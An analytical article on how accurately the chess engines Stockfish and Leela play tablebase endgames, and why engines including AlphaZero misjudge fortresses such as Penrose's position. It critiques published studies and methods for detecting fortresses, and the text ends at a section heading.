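Sadmine and colleagues compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29. They used four three-piece endgames, seven four-piece endgames, and one-per-cent samples of six five-piece endgames in which White has two pieces against a black pawn. They mainly compared what they call the engines' "raw policies". Over all 17 endgames, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, while Leela made mistakes in 1.32 and 1.07 per cent respectively.

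These averages hide large differences between endgames. The table gives the percentage of mistakes in six of them.

| Endgame | Stockfish, wins | Leela, wins | Stockfish, draws | Leela, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen v rook | 0.96 | 0.79 | 9.65 | 4.60 |
| Rook v rook | 1.63 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Rook v pawn | 3.56 | 1.17 | 4.12 | 3.14 |
| Queen v pawn | 0.46 | 0.82 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
| Queen and rook v pawn | 0.26 | 1.14 | 0.54 | 3.44 |
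| Bishop and knight v pawn | 4.34 | 3.36 | 7.50 | 3.55 |

Leela does better in most of the four-piece endgames, but with five pieces Stockfish does better in nine of the twelve groups of wins and draws. A different choice of endgames could easily have reversed the overall ranking.

The researchers then let each engine search 400 positions per move in four groups where the gap had been large. Both engines made far fewer mistakes and the gap narrowed, though Leela still played more accurately.

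The first problem with this design is that Stockfish has no policy network. Its network evaluates positions and doesn't propose moves, and the paper never explains what Stockfish's "policy" is. To choose a move with such a network, a program has to try each legal move and evaluate the result, which is a search one half-move deep. Leela's policy network ranks the moves without evaluating the positions they lead to. So the main comparison is probably between a very short search and no search.

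The strength setting is a more serious problem. The researchers wanted engines of similar strength, and wrote that the highest Elo rating available for Stockfish was 2850. But 2850 is the maximum for an option that makes Stockfish play worse. The documentation for version 14 describes the option as enabling "weaker play". A developer's note from when the option was introduced, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), explains that Stockfish converts the chosen rating into a reduced skill level. At that level, it considers several candidate moves and, by design, sometimes plays a weaker one.

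Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) used the same option in the same version, 15.1, in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. They describe its mechanism as a random bias that can favour weaker moves, and they found that their three settings did not form a consistent Elo scale. A bug fix recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) shows that the option still used a random term to choose moves in July 2026.

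According to its release note, Stockfish 15.1 was winning all the engine tournaments at full strength, and according to the Stockfish FAQ it is rated above 4000 on some lists. The developers also calibrated the option in games with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. A setting of 2850 is therefore a poor guide to the strength of an engine that searches 400 positions or none.

The handicap may not have been active. The rating has no effect unless the user turns on a separate option that limits strength, and the paper doesn't mention turning it on. If the handicap was active, some of Stockfish's mistakes may have been deliberate; otherwise, the researchers didn't match the engines as they intended.

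Leela seems to have been below full strength too. Sadmine and colleagues report that its policy network made 173 mistakes in queen against bare king. On almost the same positions, the strong network in the earlier study made none and the weak one made 109. Sadmine and colleagues don't name their network. Presumably they picked one rated near 2850, and it was clearly worse at endgames than the best one from 2021.

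The 400-position search is also unfair to Stockfish because Stockfish needs to search about two hundred times as many positions as Leela to play equally well. The FAQ gives a million positions as an example of a shallow analysis, 2,500 times the limit here. Stockfish can search 400 positions in less than a millisecond.

The figures therefore can't be used as error rates for Stockfish or to judge which engine plays endgames better. They are more useful as a guide to which endgames are difficult. Although the engines' handicaps and methods differ, both had their highest error rate for draws in queen against rook and their highest for wins in bishop and knight against pawn. The earlier study also found the draws in queen against rook unusually hard.

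The mistakes may also point to blind spots worth testing properly. With queen and rook against pawn, White could capture the pawn immediately in 87 per cent of the won positions that Stockfish got wrong, compared with 57.5 per cent of those it got right. A mistake was therefore about five times as likely when White could capture the pawn immediately as when it could not. The paper also describes the figures for queen and bishop and for queen and knight as surprising, but in those endgames mistakes were slightly less common when White could capture the pawn immediately. Only the queen-and-rook result suggests a blind spot, and it may disappear when Stockfish plays at full strength.

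Nobody appears to have published a tablebase test of any version of Stockfish or Leela from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is on hand-designed networks, which are not chess engines. A proper test of Stockfish would be practical. Searching a million positions for each of the 20.6 million four-piece positions in Haque's set, at a million positions a second, would take one processor core about 240 days, or 200 cores a little over a day.

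### How often humans go wrong

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* applies the same definition of a mistake to human games. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan extracted every position with up to six pieces from two collections, left out the lost ones, and looked up the move each player chose. This gave 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server, mostly in games with three minutes per player, and 880,000 by strong players in international tournaments.

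In the positions that amateurs reached most often, the paper's figures imply a mistake in about 4.5 per cent of decisions. The rate depends heavily on how many of the available moves are mistakes. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are mistakes, a simple formula fits the results well:

chance of a mistake = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given correct move than a given mistake. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are mistakes, the formula gives amateurs a 6 per cent chance of making a mistake and tournament players a 1 per cent chance. If nine in ten are mistakes, the chances rise to 37.5 and 8 per cent.

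Even without search, Leela's strong network makes far fewer mistakes in the four-piece endgames than the humans made in their games. But the humans faced positions from real games, often with more pieces and very little time, while the engine tests cover every position in an endgame, including many that no game would produce. The choice of positions can greatly affect the error rate. In the human results, raising the share of available moves that lose by 20 percentage points, say from 40 to 60 per cent, increased the error rate by more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it.

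In some common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones. The examples were simple wins where the worst possible outcome was a draw, so the stronger players were not taking a deliberate risk.

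## What a fortress is and how anyone knows that it holds

In a fortress, the side with less material can hold a draw without threatening anything. It sets up a barrier and moves back and forth behind it, while the opponent's extra pieces have nothing useful to attack.

In one of the simplest fortresses, White has a king, a pawn on the a-file and a bishop that moves on dark squares, but can't win against a lone black king that has reached the corner square a8. White needs to promote the pawn on a8, which is a light square. The bishop can never attack that square, the white king can't stand next to the black king, and a pawn on the a-file attacks only squares on the b-file. White therefore can't drive the black king out of the corner, or stop it from going back after it steps to a neighbouring square. If White takes away all the neighbouring squares while the king is in the corner, the result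 is stalemate, which is a draw.

### The usual marks

In most fortresses, the stronger side has no useful pawn break (a pawn advance that forces the position open), and its king has no entry square from which it could help the other pieces. The defender also always has a spare waiting move, which matters because chess players can't pass. A player is in zugzwang when every move damages a position that would be safe if passing were allowed, and a barrier that collapses in zugzwang is not a fortress.

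All of these marks appear in a well-known defence against a queen. Black has a pawn on e7, a king beside it, and a rook that shuttles between d6 and f6. The pawn protects the rook on both squares, and the rook keeps the white king from crossing the sixth rank, so the queen has to attack alone and cannot make progress. If the pawn stands just one square further forward, on e6, the queen normally wins.

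The side with less material can also draw without a fortress. In a perpetual check, the defender keeps giving checks that the opponent can't escape, and a single quiet move would usually lose. In a stalemate trick, the defender gives away its last mobile pieces so that it has no legal move left. Stalemate can also be part of a fortress, as in the corner example, where White stalemates Black by pressing too hard. With insufficient material, such as king and bishop against king, no sequence of moves leads to checkmate. In a fortress, the stronger side usually has enough material to give mate, and a careless defender can still lose.

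A tablebase lists all of these simply as draws. It can prove that a position is drawn, but someone collecting fortresses still has to work out why.

### Tables, arguments and opinions

The corner fortress has four pieces and the defence with rook and pawn has five, so tablebases settle both. Many of the most striking fortresses have long chains of blocked pawns and far too many pieces for any tablebase. Some of these have another kind of proof.

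The proof describes a set of safe positions, all with the opponent to move. After every legal move by the opponent, the defender must either be stalemated or have a reply that leads back into the set. If this holds for every position in the set, the defender can never lose, because checkmate would leave no reply. The draws in a tablebase rest on the same reasoning, with the unmarked positions as the safe set. A program has to list the safe positions one by one, but a human can sometimes describe millions of them in a sentence.

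The only evidence for other fortresses is the opinion of strong players, perhaps backed by analysis or by a failed attempt to break through. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela gave up its queen against Stockfish to set up a barrier. Stockfish had evaluated its position as winning. It spent 32 moves bringing its queen and rooks into position, then gave up both rooks trying to break in, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. McShane argues that Black's pieces covered every square where the queen could enter. He is very likely right, but Stockfish's failure to win does not prove it. In 1997 Viktor Korchnoi, with a queen against a rook, tried for more than thirty moves to get through Valery Salov's barrier before agreeing to a draw. Tablebases later showed that Korchnoi had a forced win.

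Strong players also differ in how readily they accept that a position can't be won. Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* quotes Magnus Carlsen at the 2016 world championship: "I don't believe in fortresses."

### Penrose's position

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose devised a fortress in 2017 to illustrate a difference between human and artificial intelligence, according to Futility Closet's *Black and White 256* (2020). Engines score it as hopeless for White, but a beginner can check that it is a draw. The pieces stand as follows, with White to move:

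- White: king e2; pawns a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black: king a6; queen a5; rooks a4 and b5; bishops e5, f4 and g3; pawns a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

White's pawns move up the board towards rank 8 and Black's move down towards rank 1. Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, but only the bishops can move.

| Black piece | Why it can't move |
|---|---|
| King a6 | The only neighbouring square without a black piece is b7, which the white pawn on c6 attacks |
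| Queen a5 | Black's own king, rooks and pawns fill every neighbouring square |
| Rook a4 | The queen and the pawns on a3 and b4 block it |
| Rook b5 | The queen and the pawns on b4, b6 and c5 block it |
| Pawns a7 and b6 | Black's king and rook stand in front of them |
| Pawns a3, b4 and c5 | White's pawns stand in front of them |

A pawn captures diagonally, so three of the black pawns could take something on b2, c3 or d4, but White never needs to put anything there.

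White can draw by moving the king back and forth between e2 and f3. Black's three bishops all move on dark squares. The squares e2 and f3 and those of all four white pawns are light, so the bishops can never check the king, block its path or capture a pawn. Black's other pieces remain locked in as long as White's pawns stay where they are.

The safe set consists of every position in which the locked pieces and White's pawns are on their original squares, the white king is on e2 or f3, and Black is to move. The bishops can be anywhere. Black can only move a bishop. White then moves the king to the other of its two squares, which leads back into the set. If Black offers a bishop, White can ignore it.

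White has seven legal moves in the starting position. Four are king moves, to d1, d3, f1 and f3, and all of them draw. The other three are pawn moves, and they lose:

- If the c4-pawn captures the rook on b5, the black queen recaptures with check. In zenpawn's *Penrose Puzzle*, a forum discussion of the position, one participant posted analysis by the engine Komodo, which found a forced mate in seven moves.
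- If the b3-pawn captures the rook on a4, the queen recaptures and can then leave through b3, the square that the pawn has just vacated.
- If the c6-pawn advances to c7, the bishop on e5 captures it. Nothing guards b7 any longer, so the black king gets out and the queen can follow through a6.

ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) also advises leaving the rooks and the c6-pawn alone and moving the king.

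The argument so far shows only that White can avoid losing. The position is a draw only if Black can avoid losing too, and White would win by getting the c6-pawn to c8. Black can leave the bishops on f4 and g3, where they protect each other, and move the third bishop from e5 to d4, then back and forth between d4 and c3. Black pawns protect it on both squares, so the white king can't capture any of the bishops. Once the third bishop has left e5, the bishop on f4 can capture the pawn along the diagonal if it advances to c7. The white king can't block that diagonal, because it would be stepping into check.

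The Penrose Institute, which published the puzzle, suggested that White might trick Black into losing. Frederic Friedel's ChessBase article gives a line in which this happens, but Black has to move all three bishops off the diagonal that guards c7 while the white king walks up the board to support the pawn. Friedel calls it a "pointless helpmate", meaning that Black has to cooperate.

The position has 17 pieces, far too many for any general tablebase, but most of them can't move. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer in the forum discussion, points out that the position is effectively three bishops against a king, and estimates that a program could generate a tablebase for it in about a tenth of a second. With all three bishops on the board, there are fewer than 300,000 such positions, because the bishops have only 26 dark squares available.

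The proof depends on details that are easy to overlook. If one of the three bishops moved on light squares, it could attack White's pawns and the argument would fail, although the position would look much the same.

### The knight that could not hold

*Chess Studies*, published by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz in 1851, includes a position in which a king and knight defend against a king and two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner, for example on b7, with its king beside it. Kling and Horwitz wrote that the bishops usually win, but can't if the defender reaches a position like this. According to EG, they gave no analysis, and every later authority agreed with them.

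In 1972 John Roycroft, the editor of EG, showed that the bishops can force the defender out of the corner, so the formation was not a fortress as it stood. But he thought the defender might be able to run to another corner and set it up again. As late as 1981, the grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed the position as unresolved but "probably a draw", according to a Stockfish developer's note, NextChessMove's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*.

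Practical play seemed to support the old verdict. In 1977 József Pintér had the knight against David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title. Pintér set up the formation in three corners in turn, then claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule.

Ken Thompson's tablebase settled the question in 1983, 132 years after the book appeared. Apart from a few positions with an immediate draw, the bishops always win. The longest win takes 66 moves, but the win from Kling and Horwitz's position takes 45, so the fifty-move rule doesn't save the defender there. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, notes that two independent computer analyses refuted Kling and Horwitz's assessment.

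EG's account of the longest wins shows why the old belief in the fortress was wrong. White first needs 11 or 12 moves to free the bishops, and Black reaches the supposed fortress 14 or 15 moves later. White then forces Black out. In the next phase, which lasts about 23 moves and which EG describes as slow, mysterious and absent from any book, Black repeatedly comes close to setting up the formation again, and White prevents it each time. White wins the knight about a dozen moves later.

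People had assumed that a defender driven out of one corner could always return to the safe set by reaching another corner. Nobody had checked this against every white move, and the moves that refute it were too hard for humans to find.

The endgame of queen against two bishops has a similar history. According to Stiller, the view that it is generally a draw goes back to Alessandro Salvio in 1634. Giovanni Lolli agreed in 1763, and that view stood until Thompson's computer found wins that take up to 71 moves. Here the experts did have a real fortress, a formation of king and bishops given by Lolli that the queen can't break, but in most positions the queen can prevent the bishops from reaching it. Whether a fortress holds is therefore a separate question from whether the defender can reach it in time.

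Short arguments can also fail because of a single move. In a 1959 game, Norman Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight and announced that the resulting position was a draw. He reasoned that a queen can't give mate alone and that Black's king and pawn could not approach to help it. Tablebases show that Black could win in 19 moves, starting with a queen check that exploited an unprotected rook. Whitaker had reasoned about the position with his defence in place, but it was Black's turn to move and the defence was not yet set up.

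### Petrosian against Hazai

Arshak Petrosian, aged 16, and László Hazai, aged 17, played each other at a junior tournament in Belgium in July 1970. Belgian Chess History's *BOBCH #2* says that Petrosian had reached a winning position when Hazai suddenly gave away his queen.

The full game appears in ChessBase's *Computer Challenge 01*. Before the sacrifice, each side had a queen and eight pawns, plus a knight for White and a bishop for Black. Most of the pawns were already blocked, but Black's pawn on a5 was weak and White was preparing to win it. On move 45, Hazai put his queen on b6, where White's knight could take it. Petrosian took it at once, and Hazai recaptured with his c-pawn, which closed the queenside and protected the pawn on a5.

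Only the kingside was still open. Petrosian advanced his h-pawn to let his queen in, but Hazai gave back the pawn he had won there and blocked that side too. Petrosian now had a queen against a bishop, with seven pawns each, and no pawn move could open the position. The queen could get past the barrier only by capturing a protected piece or pawn and being captured in return. The players moved back and forth for six moves and agreed to a draw.

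The final barrier seems to hold. It has 18 pieces, too many for any tablebase, and a complete proof would have to cover every possible queen sacrifice as well as the quiet moves. McShane considers one sacrifice, the capture on a5, and says it doesn't work while Black's bishop is still on g3.

Later analysis overturned the idea that Hazai's sacrifice saved the game by force. McShane reports that White could have won by delaying the capture, for example by first moving the queen to c1. If the same exchanges followed, White's queen could then go to h1 and enter on h3 before Black closed the kingside. If this analysis is right, taking Black's queen immediately turned a win into a draw. The endgame specialist Karsten Müller calls the ending "very deep" and refers to two articles that Péter Prohászka wrote about it in 2021.

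The game therefore provides two test positions. Once the barrier is complete, an engine that puts White far ahead has misjudged a draw. Before the capture, an evaluation in White's favour is correct, and the test is whether the engine avoids taking the queen too soon. Copeland cites the game as an example of engines' greed and says they would gladly take the queen. A tester who counts that as a mistake has to rely on the analysis that gives White a win, because no tablebase covers positions with 22 pieces.

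### What a test can rely on

A wrongly labelled fortress can make a better engine look worse. Suppose a test labels 100 positions as fortresses, but the stronger side can win five of them. An engine that judged every position correctly would score 95, while one that called every blocked position a draw would score 100. A test built in 1980 could easily have included Kling and Horwitz's position and counted the right answer as an error.

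Tablebase fortresses avoid this problem, but they have few pieces and may not resemble the blocked positions with many pawns that arise in real games. Safe-set arguments can cover some of those larger positions if someone has checked every move the opponent could make, including sacrifices. For the rest, researchers should analyse the position further before they count a disagreement between an engine and an expert as an engine error. The same applies to fortresses from Mark Dvoretsky's endgame manual, which researchers have used as test material, when a position is too large for a tablebase and the printed analysis leaves some of the opponent's tries unanswered.

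## Why engines misjudge fortresses

A longer search often corrects a bad evaluation. In the pawn ending where Leela's value network underrated the winning pawn move, its predictions became accurate once the search reached the check that wins Black's queen. In a fortress, the search never reaches a decisive move like this. The attacker can manoeuvre for as long as the rules allow, but every line ends with the attacker still ahead in material and the barrier intact.

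### Searching without finding the draw

Suppose an engine evaluates every position in some fortress at between +2.80 and +3.20. Stockfish's search passes the value of one of its final positions back up the tree, so the result also lies between +2.80 and +3.20. Leela averages its predictions, so its result stays in the same range. Averaging doesn't cancel the errors, because they all favour the attacker.

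Engines score repetitions as 0.00, so some lines end in a visible draw. This has little effect on the evaluation, because the search selects any line that keeps +2.80 for the attacker over a draw. In the Penrose position, Black can move the three bishops for a very long time without repeating a position. The fifty-move rule still applies, but few searches reach a hundred half-moves ahead.

In May 2025, Blass, in *a bug in stockfish?*, posted a position on a computer-chess forum that shows the rule coming into view. White is to move:

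- White: king g2; pawns a5, b4, c3, d2, d4, f3 and g3.
- Black: king b7; rook g8; pawns a6, b5, c4 and d5.

Black has a rook for three pawns, but White can hold the draw. The white pawns on f3 and g3 guard e4, f4, g4 and h4, which keeps the black king out, and the white king can respond to the rook by moving between the f-file and the g-file.

A development build of Stockfish still put Black about two pawns ahead after examining 3.4 billion positions and reaching a depth of only 13. Another forum member found that version 16 searched the position normally and suspected a bug in later versions, so the slow search and the wrong score may be separate faults. Leela put Black one pawn ahead after 44 million positions and still did after 123 million.

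Peter Martan, who took part in the discussion, then had Leela defend White's position against Stockfish. Neither engine made a capture or a pawn move. The table gives their scores from White's point of view.

| Move | Stockfish (Black) | Leela (White) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.76 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −1.67 | −0.98 |
| 20 | −1.44 | −0.98 |
| 30 | −1.17 | −0.97 |
| 37 | −1.02 | −0.93 |
| 41 | −0.87 | −0.62 |
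| 43 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 44 | 0.00 | −0.64 |
| 46 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| 49 | Draw agreed | 0.00 |

Stockfish's score collapsed on move 43, when 15 of the hundred half-moves allowed by the fifty-move rule remained and it was searching to a depth of 13. The score had drifted slowly before that, at least partly because Stockfish scales its evaluations down as the fifty-move count rises. Leela's score hardly changed for 37 moves, although its network receives the count as an input.

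### Right moves with wrong scores

Leela held the draw in that game while scoring its own position as worse until nearly the end. Datta, in *CHESS#1244*, describes the same thing in the Penrose position, where an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws while assessing its position as lost. To play well, an engine only has to rank the available moves correctly. The pawn captures in the Penrose position allow a quick checkmate, which a search finds easily. The king moves leave White far behind on material, but that still scores better than being mated.

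The misjudgment does more harm earlier in a game, when a player decides whether to enter a fortress. An attacker may allow one and throw away a win, and a defender may miss its only chance of a draw. Louis Zulli made a similar point in 2020 in the forum discussion *Funny fortress position* (zamar, 2010), which began with a fortress that Stockfish had scored at +4. By then, some engines could recognise this fortress when it was on the board. Zulli objected that this doesn't help if the engine still evaluates it at about +5 when it appears at the end of a line in a middlegame search. The engine will then never steer towards the draw.

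### A queen for a barrier

In the April 2025 game against Stockfish, Leela reached a fortress. On move 47 Stockfish put a knight on f5, Leela's queen captured it, and a pawn recaptured. Stockfish now had a queen and two rooks against a rook, a bishop and a knight.

On the day of the game, Uski posted the moves in the forum thread *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, and other members ran the position through several engines. Leela 0.31 chose the sacrifice after examining only five positions. It evaluated White as slightly less than a pawn ahead after the sacrifice and more than eight pawns ahead after the next-best move. After ten minutes and 12 million positions, it still had White about one pawn ahead after the sacrifice.

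Stockfish 17.1 also ranked the sacrifice first after Martan had stepped it forwards and backwards through the game. It gave White +3.12 after the sacrifice and +5.27 after the next-best move. The two engines therefore ranked the same move first but scored it differently. Stockfish 16.1 took more than four minutes on twelve cores to rank the sacrifice first, and its score was still above +2 several minutes later.

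Stockfish's later play fits the explanation based on the fifty-move rule. Its first rook sacrifice came on move 83, after 34 moves without a capture or a pawn move. The fifty-move draw was then only 31 half-moves away, close enough for a search to reach, and the sacrifice restarted the count. Stockfish was probably choosing between a draw and a sacrifice that it still scored in its own favour.

An engine can lose by pressing too hard in a closed position. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 game against Rybka, the leading engine of the time, in which the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position and offered sacrifices until the engine overreached and lost.

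The game is good evidence that Stockfish misjudged the position, but it doesn't show that Stockfish made a mistake, because nobody has proved that it had a win before it put the knight on f5. Similar cases occur in the strongest tournaments. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports two queen-against-rook fortresses early in a championship match between the same two engines, and in one of them Stockfish evaluated its position as winning for a while.

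### Plaskett's puzzle

Leela isn't better than Stockfish at every kind of difficult position. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk gave both engines the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle. Stockfish 14 found the forced checkmate after examining about 1.9 billion positions. The preprint reports that this took 24 minutes on a desktop-class processor. Leela examined 60 million positions and did not find the checkmate.

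The comparison favored Leela. In tournament conditions at the time, Stockfish examined about 1,084 times as many positions as Leela. By that standard, the researchers gave Leela 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish.

Leela mostly searched the wrong move. White wins by giving check with the knight on f6 and letting Black capture the knight two moves later. The policy network gave this check a probability of 7.4 per cent, and only 0.36 per cent of the positions searched, about 216,000, came after it. More than 92 per cent came after a knight capture on e3. The value network predicted a loss after every move, and in such cases Leela favours moves that should make the game last longer.

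Once the researchers played the check for Leela, it found the checkmate after searching 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. Leela was therefore very efficient on the right line but had been unable to find that line by itself.

An engine can easily overlook the winning line in Plaskett's puzzle, but the line ends in checkmate, so the engine's score becomes correct once its search reaches the mate. Stockfish's broad search suits this kind of problem. In a fortress, a broad search mostly reaches more positions that the engine misjudges in the same way, so a better evaluation helps more. Leela scored Blass's position and the April 2025 game closer to a draw than Stockfish did, which suggests that its larger network recognises barriers somewhat better. Two positions and one puzzle are too few to show that this is generally true.

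### Why self-play rarely produces fortresses

Leela's value network can learn that a barrier holds only if such barriers occur in Leela's games against itself. Zahavy and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that AlphaZero hardly ever meets them. Its training games start from the normal opening position, and it settles on a narrower range of good moves as it improves, so positions that arise only from weak or unusual play become rarer. AlphaZero also stops choosing its moves at random after the first 30 moves of a training game, but pawn chains usually take a long time to lock.

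The misjudgment may also sustain itself. An engine that scores a fortress as lost is unlikely to build one when defending, so it plays few games that could correct the error. Stockfish probably makes the same error, since its developers train it on positions that Leela has scored.

### Training AlphaZero on fortresses

Zahavy and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the positions from which AlphaZero started its training games. They used two sets of test positions. The "Penrose set" contains 53 positions, including the original Penrose position, a second one by Penrose, variations on both, published fortresses, and blocked positions that the researchers composed. It tests only the engine's evaluation, not its choice of move. The engine's value after searching must be within 0.25 of the correct result, on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. The "Challenge set" contains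 15 puzzles in which the engine has to find a series of moves.

The researchers used a lightly trained version of AlphaZero with a million simulations per position. They tested it after ordinary self-play, then trained it again with half of the games starting from positions in the two sets. AlphaZero never received the solutions, but learned from the results of playing the positions out against itself. A game that starts in a fortress will normally end in a draw whatever the engine's evaluation, so the result corrects the error that the search could not.

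The table shows the percentage of correct answers as the researchers added one change after another.

| Training | Penrose set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 3.64 | 11.76 |
| Half the games start from test positions | 96.23 | 76.47 |
| Plus starts from later positions in the puzzles | 96.23 | 88.23 |
| Plus more random moves at the start of games | 96.23 | 94.11 |
| Plus different half-move clocks | 100 | 94.11 |

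The half-move clock is the counter for the fifty-move rule, which ends the game in a draw when the clock reaches 100. In the earlier runs, every test position entered training with the clock at zero. The last run also used clocks of 20, 40, 60 and 80. A game that starts at 80 is drawn after 20 more half-moves without a capture or pawn move, which is much easier for the network to learn. It can then use what it has learned to judge positions with a lower count, much as a tablebase program works backwards from finished games. But the change added only two correct answers, apparently in a single run, so the improvement could be due to chance.

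Some of the percentages don't fit the stated sizes of the sets. With 53 positions, 51 correct answers give 96.23 per cent, but no whole number gives 3.64 per cent, which fits 2 out of 55. The Challenge figures fit 17 puzzles instead of 15, with 2, 13, 15 and 16 solved. The researchers may have changed the sets between experiments. The discrepancies are far too small to explain the improvement.

AlphaZero's score of 96 per cent on positions it had practised does not measure how well it judges new ones. The researchers therefore trained it on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the other 17. It judged 15 of them correctly, or 88.24 per cent.

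In a harder split, they held back the original Penrose position and its 16 variations and trained AlphaZero on the other 36 positions, which included Penrose's second position and its variations. AlphaZero judged only 2 of the 17 held-back positions correctly, or 11.76 per cent. The main text describes this as training on one Penrose position and testing on the other, but the appendix shows that there were 36 training positions.

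The 88 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the correct answer is a draw in 46 of the 53 positions. A program that always answered "draw" would score 87 per cent on the full set and get about 15 out of 17 right in a random test. AlphaZero may have learned little more than to answer "draw". By contrast, the 51 correct answers after practice on the whole set must include at least five of the seven wins and losses.

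The failure on the harder split is more revealing because it shows that, after practising on 36 mostly drawn and mostly blocked positions, AlphaZero had not even learned to expect a draw in a different kind of blockade. Fifteen of the 17 positions in that split are also draws, so always answering "draw" would again have scored 88 per cent.

### A blind spot with an uneven edge

A systematic error, unlike an isolated slip, should persist when a position changes slightly in ways that don't matter. The Penrose set comes close to testing this, because it contains many variations in which an added or missing piece doesn't change the result. Ordinary AlphaZero got only two positions right, so its errors were systematic.

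Longer training helped considerably. In a separate comparison, Zahavy and colleagues report that a fully trained AlphaZero scored 41 per cent on the Penrose set with a million simulations and 45 per cent with a hundred million. On about 200 hard puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected, the same increase raised its score from 32 to 66 per cent. A hundred times more search therefore fixed many of its errors on these puzzles but very few on fortresses.

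Stockfish 15 gained more from extra time, scoring 42 per cent on the Penrose set with two minutes per position and 57 per cent with twenty. In some of these positions the attacker has very few moves, so a search may get deep enough to reach the fifty-move limit. Even so, always answering "draw" would have beaten every engine in the comparison.

The researchers' notes on individual positions show how irregular the blind spot is. They checked variations of the Penrose position with a web version of Stockfish, which was below full strength:

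| Black's mobile material | Stockfish's judgment |
|---|---|
| One bishop | Correct |
| Two bishops | Wrong |
| One bishop, with three extra pawns on the f-file | Correct |
| One bishop, with four extra pawns on the f-file | Wrong |

Material and the number of available moves probably both contribute to this error. Material alone can't explain it, because three pawns are worth about as much as the second bishop. Nor can the number of available moves alone, because the fourth pawn stands behind the other three and cannot move. Stockfish also made the opposite error in one position of the set, predicting a draw where White has a concrete way to win.

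These scores don't measure how often engines misjudge fortresses in real games. The researchers chose positions that would confuse engines, and they say some contain more bishops than a normal game could produce. The correct answers also rest mainly on human analysis, including the classification of Petrosian's position against Hazai before the queen capture as a win. But "blind spot" is still the right description, because the engines fail on many related positions and rarely on ordinary ones.

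### Missing experience or a flaw in the method

The training experiment shows that lack of experience is a large part of the cause. The researchers kept AlphaZero's network design and basic search method but changed the games it learned from, and its score rose from near zero to near the maximum. They conclude that nothing fundamental prevents a program from judging these positions correctly, and they contrast this with Penrose's view that human creativity is not entirely a matter of computation.

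Inexperience with fortresses does so much damage because search cannot correct for it. Alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search both follow individual lines, so if the evaluation is wrong throughout a fortress, neither can discover the error before the fifty-move limit. A human who has understood one Penrose position can apply the same argument to another, because the argument covers a whole set of positions, but these searches never construct one. AlphaZero's poor result on the harder split suggests that its network had not learned an equivalent argument either, although 36 positions are very few and a larger, more varied collection might have taught it more.

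A change to the search can help even without new training. Joseph Ellis's engine Crystal, a modified Stockfish, searches deeper in lines where the pieces move around without making progress. Version 8 scored Blass's position at 0.00 within seconds, but version 9 did not, so the remedy is fragile. In the position from the April 2025 game, Crystal came close to 0.00, but in one run it still put White ahead by a tenth of a pawn after examining more than a hundred billion positions.

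Nobody appears to have published a fortress test of Stockfish 18 or 19. The most recent results, from forum experiments in 2025, cover only a few positions. The AlphaZero paper prints all 53 positions of the Penrose set, and a current engine could analyze them in less than two hours at two minutes each.

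## Warning signs that do not need a known answer

Tablebases and fortress proofs can show that an engine is wrong in a particular position, but a player analysing an ordinary middlegame has neither. Researchers have looked for warning signs in the engine's own output, meaning patterns that suggest a misjudgment. A good warning sign appears often when the engine is wrong and rarely when it is right, but measuring those rates still requires positions whose true values are known.

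### Scores that level off

In a won position, deeper search usually reveals progress, such as a pawn getting closer to promotion or the defending king running out of squares, so the score tends to rise with depth. A fortress allows no progress, so the score should level off, however high it is. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, propose using this levelling off to recognise fortresses. They also expect several moves to get almost the same score, because none of them makes progress.

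In one test, Rybka and Houdini, two of the top engines of the time, searched twelve positions that Mark Dvoretsky's endgame manual describes as fortresses, at depths from 2 to 20. Beyond some depth in each position, both engines' scores hardly changed, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's. In one simple fortress, Rybka's five best moves had practically the same score from depth 9 onwards.

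Another of their examples is the barrier that Hazai built against Petrosian. Rybka's score stayed between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20. These scores are presumably from Black's point of view, since White has the extra material. Guid and Bratko suggest that a program could use this flat score to reject the capture of Black's queen and look for another plan. Dvoretsky gives a plan in which White regroups the king and knight and wins the pawn on a5.

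The claim that winning scores rise with search depth comes from Guid's doctoral thesis, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (2010). He ran the engines Crafty and Rybka on more than 40,000 positions from world championship games, at depths from 2 to 12, and sorted the positions by their final score. Where that score put White more than two pawns ahead, the average score rose steadily with depth.

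But the score at depth 12 is not the true value, and sorting positions by it produces some of this rise automatically. Even if scores changed at random with depth, the positions with the highest final scores would on average have started lower. Guid also found that when Rybka's final score was within about half a pawn of zero, the earlier scores had on average been further from zero. Random changes would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so this is better evidence that depth has a real effect.

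Guid and Bratko (2017) again found in *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* that scores rise in won positions, and they repeated the fortress test with Stockfish 8. They still call detecting fortresses "an unsolved task".

### How often a flat score is a false alarm

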